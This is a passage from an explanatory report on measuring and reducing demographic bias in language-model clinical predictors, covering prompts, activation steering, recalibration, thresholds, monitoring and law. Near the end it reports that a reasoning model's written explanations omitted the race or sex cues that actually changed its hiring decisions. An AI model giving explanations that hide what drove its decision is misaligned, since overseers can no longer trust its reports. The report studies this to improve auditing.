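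The triage audit described earlier is less encouraging, since its models changed their answers even though the prompt listed the characteristics to ignore. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, offer one explanation for such mixed results, although they studied hiring rather than medicine. They gave models pairs of job applications that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or sex. With short, simple prompts, four different anti-bias instructions nearly eliminated the gaps in interview rates. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the same instructions, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

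If clinical prompts behave in the same way, an instruction that works on a three-sentence case may fail on a ten-page record. A hospital should therefore test the instruction on notes as long and untidy as its own.

Telling a model to consider fairness can also lead it to add demographic details. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, gave 47 models 500 medical exam questions each, with and without a sentence asking them to consider equity. With the sentence, 33.1% of answers mentioned demographic details that were not in the question, compared with 0.7% without it. Other added instructions had far less effect. Most of the added details were general statements about populations, and only 0.71% of responses attributed an invented detail to the patient.

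Adding demographic details changed the answer in 2.4% of responses, nearly always to a wrong option. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, so either other answers improved or the language model that judged these changes attributed too many of them to the demographic details. The study also used exam questions with fixed answers, so it can't show whether such a prompt would make a triage model fairer.

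### Steering the model as it runs

Steering changes a model's internal vectors, but not its weights, while it processes a case. It applies a correction to every patient's case or only to those that seem to need it, whereas activation patching is an experiment.

Karvonen and Marks first ran their models on invented decision scenarios and averaged the internal vectors for each group. Let u be the direction in which the two averages differ, scaled to length 1, and b the midpoint between the groups along that direction. Each vector v then becomes:

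v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the average position along u is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so the midpoint b is 2. Every applicant moves to 2, including one who starts at 2.8. The projection methods used to debias checkpoints would move everyone to 0, a position typical of neither group. In early tests, setting the value to zero badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, while moving it to the midpoint damaged them much less.

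Steering at every layer cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in all four open models, including in the realistic settings where instructions had failed. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was the name of a college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

These results may not carry over to medicine, where race and sex can share a direction with real diseases in the model's internal representations. In the clinical tests by Ahsan and Wallace, deleting race features barely changed the models' answers, and deleting them in five layers at once did no better. The written instruction worked better than deletion on those tests, the reverse of the hiring result. The two studies steered the models in different ways, so the disagreement could come from the method as well as the task.

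In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier to recognise the internal vectors that precede a stereotyped answer. They also use 110 pairs of examples to calculate the average difference between vectors for biased and unbiased answers. The software adds this difference to the model's vector in one middle layer only when the classifier detects bias.

FairSteer raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 71% to 90% on BBQ, a general test in which the right answer is often that there isn't enough information. But FairSteer's classifier was trained on BBQ questions, and the evaluation seems to have reused most of them. The six models tested improved by only 0.4 to 1.5 points on a separate test of preference for stereotyped sentences, and Li and colleagues used no clinical data.

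Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested FairSteer on clinical text in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each of 16 diseases was present in hospital discharge summaries, telling it in one run that the patient was a man and in another that the patient was a woman. They also tested several prompts and their own method, which compares how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no" in a middle layer and in the last layer. If the leaning has grown, the method strengthens it. If a leaning towards "yes" has not grown, the method pushes the model towards "no". Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

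| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use clinical findings only | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Prompt to be objective | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| FairSteer (on about 70% of the summaries) | 11.0% | 1.5% | +19 |
| Trajectory-guided steering | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |

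The very poor result for step-by-step reasoning may be partly due to the scoring, which counted any reply outside the permitted options as wrong. On the same 70% of summaries as FairSteer, the new method gained 146 correct answers. Its full gain was 201, only about 1% of roughly 17,000 predictions.

The method reduced the share of cases in which the answer changed with the stated gender from 25.1% to 21.5%. For hypertension, the share fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, but it rose for two other diseases. The researchers changed the gender in the prompt but not in the note, so one prompt in each pair could contradict the note, and some answers may have changed for that reason. They also did not report a comparison of missed diagnoses between men and women, so the study shows that answers became somewhat more consistent, but not that the disparity shrank.

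Steering is still experimental for hospitals. It requires access to the model's internal vectors, which a vendor's online service usually doesn't provide, and a correction calculated for one model won't work for another.

### Recalibration and separate thresholds

If a predictor outputs a risk score, a hospital can recalibrate the score for each group of patients. For example, if 30% of the patients in a group who scored 20% turn out to be ill, the software reports 30% instead of 20% for later patients in that group. The hospital can also leave the scores alone and change the score at which staff act for each group, which is called threshold adjustment. Both methods require data from enough patients in each group, and the hospital has to know which group a new patient belongs to.

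The right choice depends on why the predictor misses more patients in one group. Suppose it gives one of three scores, and that the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups:

| Predicted risk | Group A: patients (ill) | Group B: patients (ill) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 (160) | 100 (40) |
| 20% | 200 (40) | 200 (40) |
| 5% | 400 (20) | 700 (35) |

If staff act on any risk above 30%, they find 160 of the 220 ill patients in group A (73%) but only 40 of the 115 in group B (35%). Recalibration can't close this gap because the scores are already correct. Lowering the threshold to 15% for group B alone raises the share of its ill patients found to 70%. But staff would then act on a 20% risk in group B and ignore the same risk in group A. False alarms in group B would also rise from 60 to 220.

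The disease is nearly twice as common in group A, which creates the conflict between fairness measures described earlier. With these scores, no choice of thresholds can both detect the same share of ill patients in each group and treat patients at equal risk the same way.

Now suppose a follow-up finds 80 ill patients, instead of 40, among the 200 in group B who scored 20%. Their true risk is 40%. Recalibration would raise their scores above the common threshold, and staff would treat patients with the same risk the same way. A hospital should therefore check calibration in each group before it considers separate thresholds.

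Separate thresholds for racial groups also raise legal doubts, since the hospital would treat two patients with the same score differently because of race. US law has explicitly banned different cut-off scores by race in employment since 1991. That ban doesn't cover medicine, but civil rights law also forbids racial discrimination in healthcare. It is unclear whether a court would accept the aim of equalising error rates as a defence. Recalibrating by race could raise the same objection. Using age or sex is easier to defend where there is a medical reason.

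Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids the problem. In the first example, a threshold of 15% for both groups finds 91% of the ill patients in group A and 70% in group B. The gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 21, and neither group does worse. However, 400 more patients have to be examined, which may be acceptable if each needs a blood test but not if each needs an intensive care bed.

### Monitoring

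A hospital should start with a silent trial, in which the predictor scores real patients but staff don't see the results. NYUTron went through one in 2022. Once staff see the scores, they may act on a warning and prevent a readmission, and the warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. A silent trial avoids this distortion, so it is the best chance to measure missed cases and false alarms in each group.

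Monitoring is slow for small groups. As calculated earlier, measuring a true-positive rate of about 80% to within 10 points takes about 61 true cases. A group with five such cases a month would take about a year to reach that number. In the meantime, paired cases can provide some of the missing evidence.

Some changes call for a repeat audit straight away:

- **A new base model.** This includes an update by a vendor, which may arrive without the hospital asking for it.
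- **A new prompt.** In the study by Mardian and Liu, a single sentence changed how often models brought up race.
- **A new population.** A predictor tested on adults in one city may fail when the hospital opens a clinic elsewhere or extends its use to children.

The hospital should also decide in advance when it will withdraw the predictor, and how staff will work without it. For example, it could investigate whenever the measured true-positive rate in any group falls below 75%, and withdraw the predictor if the whole 95% interval is below 75%. If the predictor finds 38 of 61 true cases in a group (62%), the interval runs from about 50% to just under 75%, so the hospital would withdraw it. If the predictor finds 43 (70%), the interval extends to about 82%, so the hospital would investigate while collecting more cases.

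Reading a model's explanations is no substitute for counting its errors, because the explanations can leave out a bias that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 job applications for which a reasoning model changed its decision with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either characteristic.

Published studies rarely include such checks. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions. Only 13 mentioned bias encoded in the model, and five mentioned fairness between groups. Only 43 gave any demographic information about the people in their data. None described a systematic trial in realistic clinical conditions, and the reviewers knew of no system in routine care. Two-thirds of the papers used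 posts from social media or online forums, so the review mostly describes research prototypes. Hospitals may be running more careful checks on the products they use without publishing the results.

### Legal duties

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 health department rule applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patients. Since May 2025, hospitals covered by the rule have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A predictor that reads free text may infer a patient's race without having any such input, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to it.

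A separate American rule, as adopted, required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, starting in January 2025. This included how the developers had tested the tools' validity and fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements. A hospital should check what its vendor still has to disclose, and can ask for the same information in its contract.

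The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes emergency triage systems and AI medical devices that need an outside assessment as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for possible bias, and under strict conditions they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct that bias. Hospitals that use these systems must monitor them, keep their logs and assign trained people to oversee them. If a hospital has reason to think a system poses a risk to health or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital that develops its own predictor may also have the provider's duties.

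The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so hospitals need to check which one applies to their system. Neither the Act nor the American rules set a maximum gap in error rates between groups, which leaves each hospital to choose its own limit.
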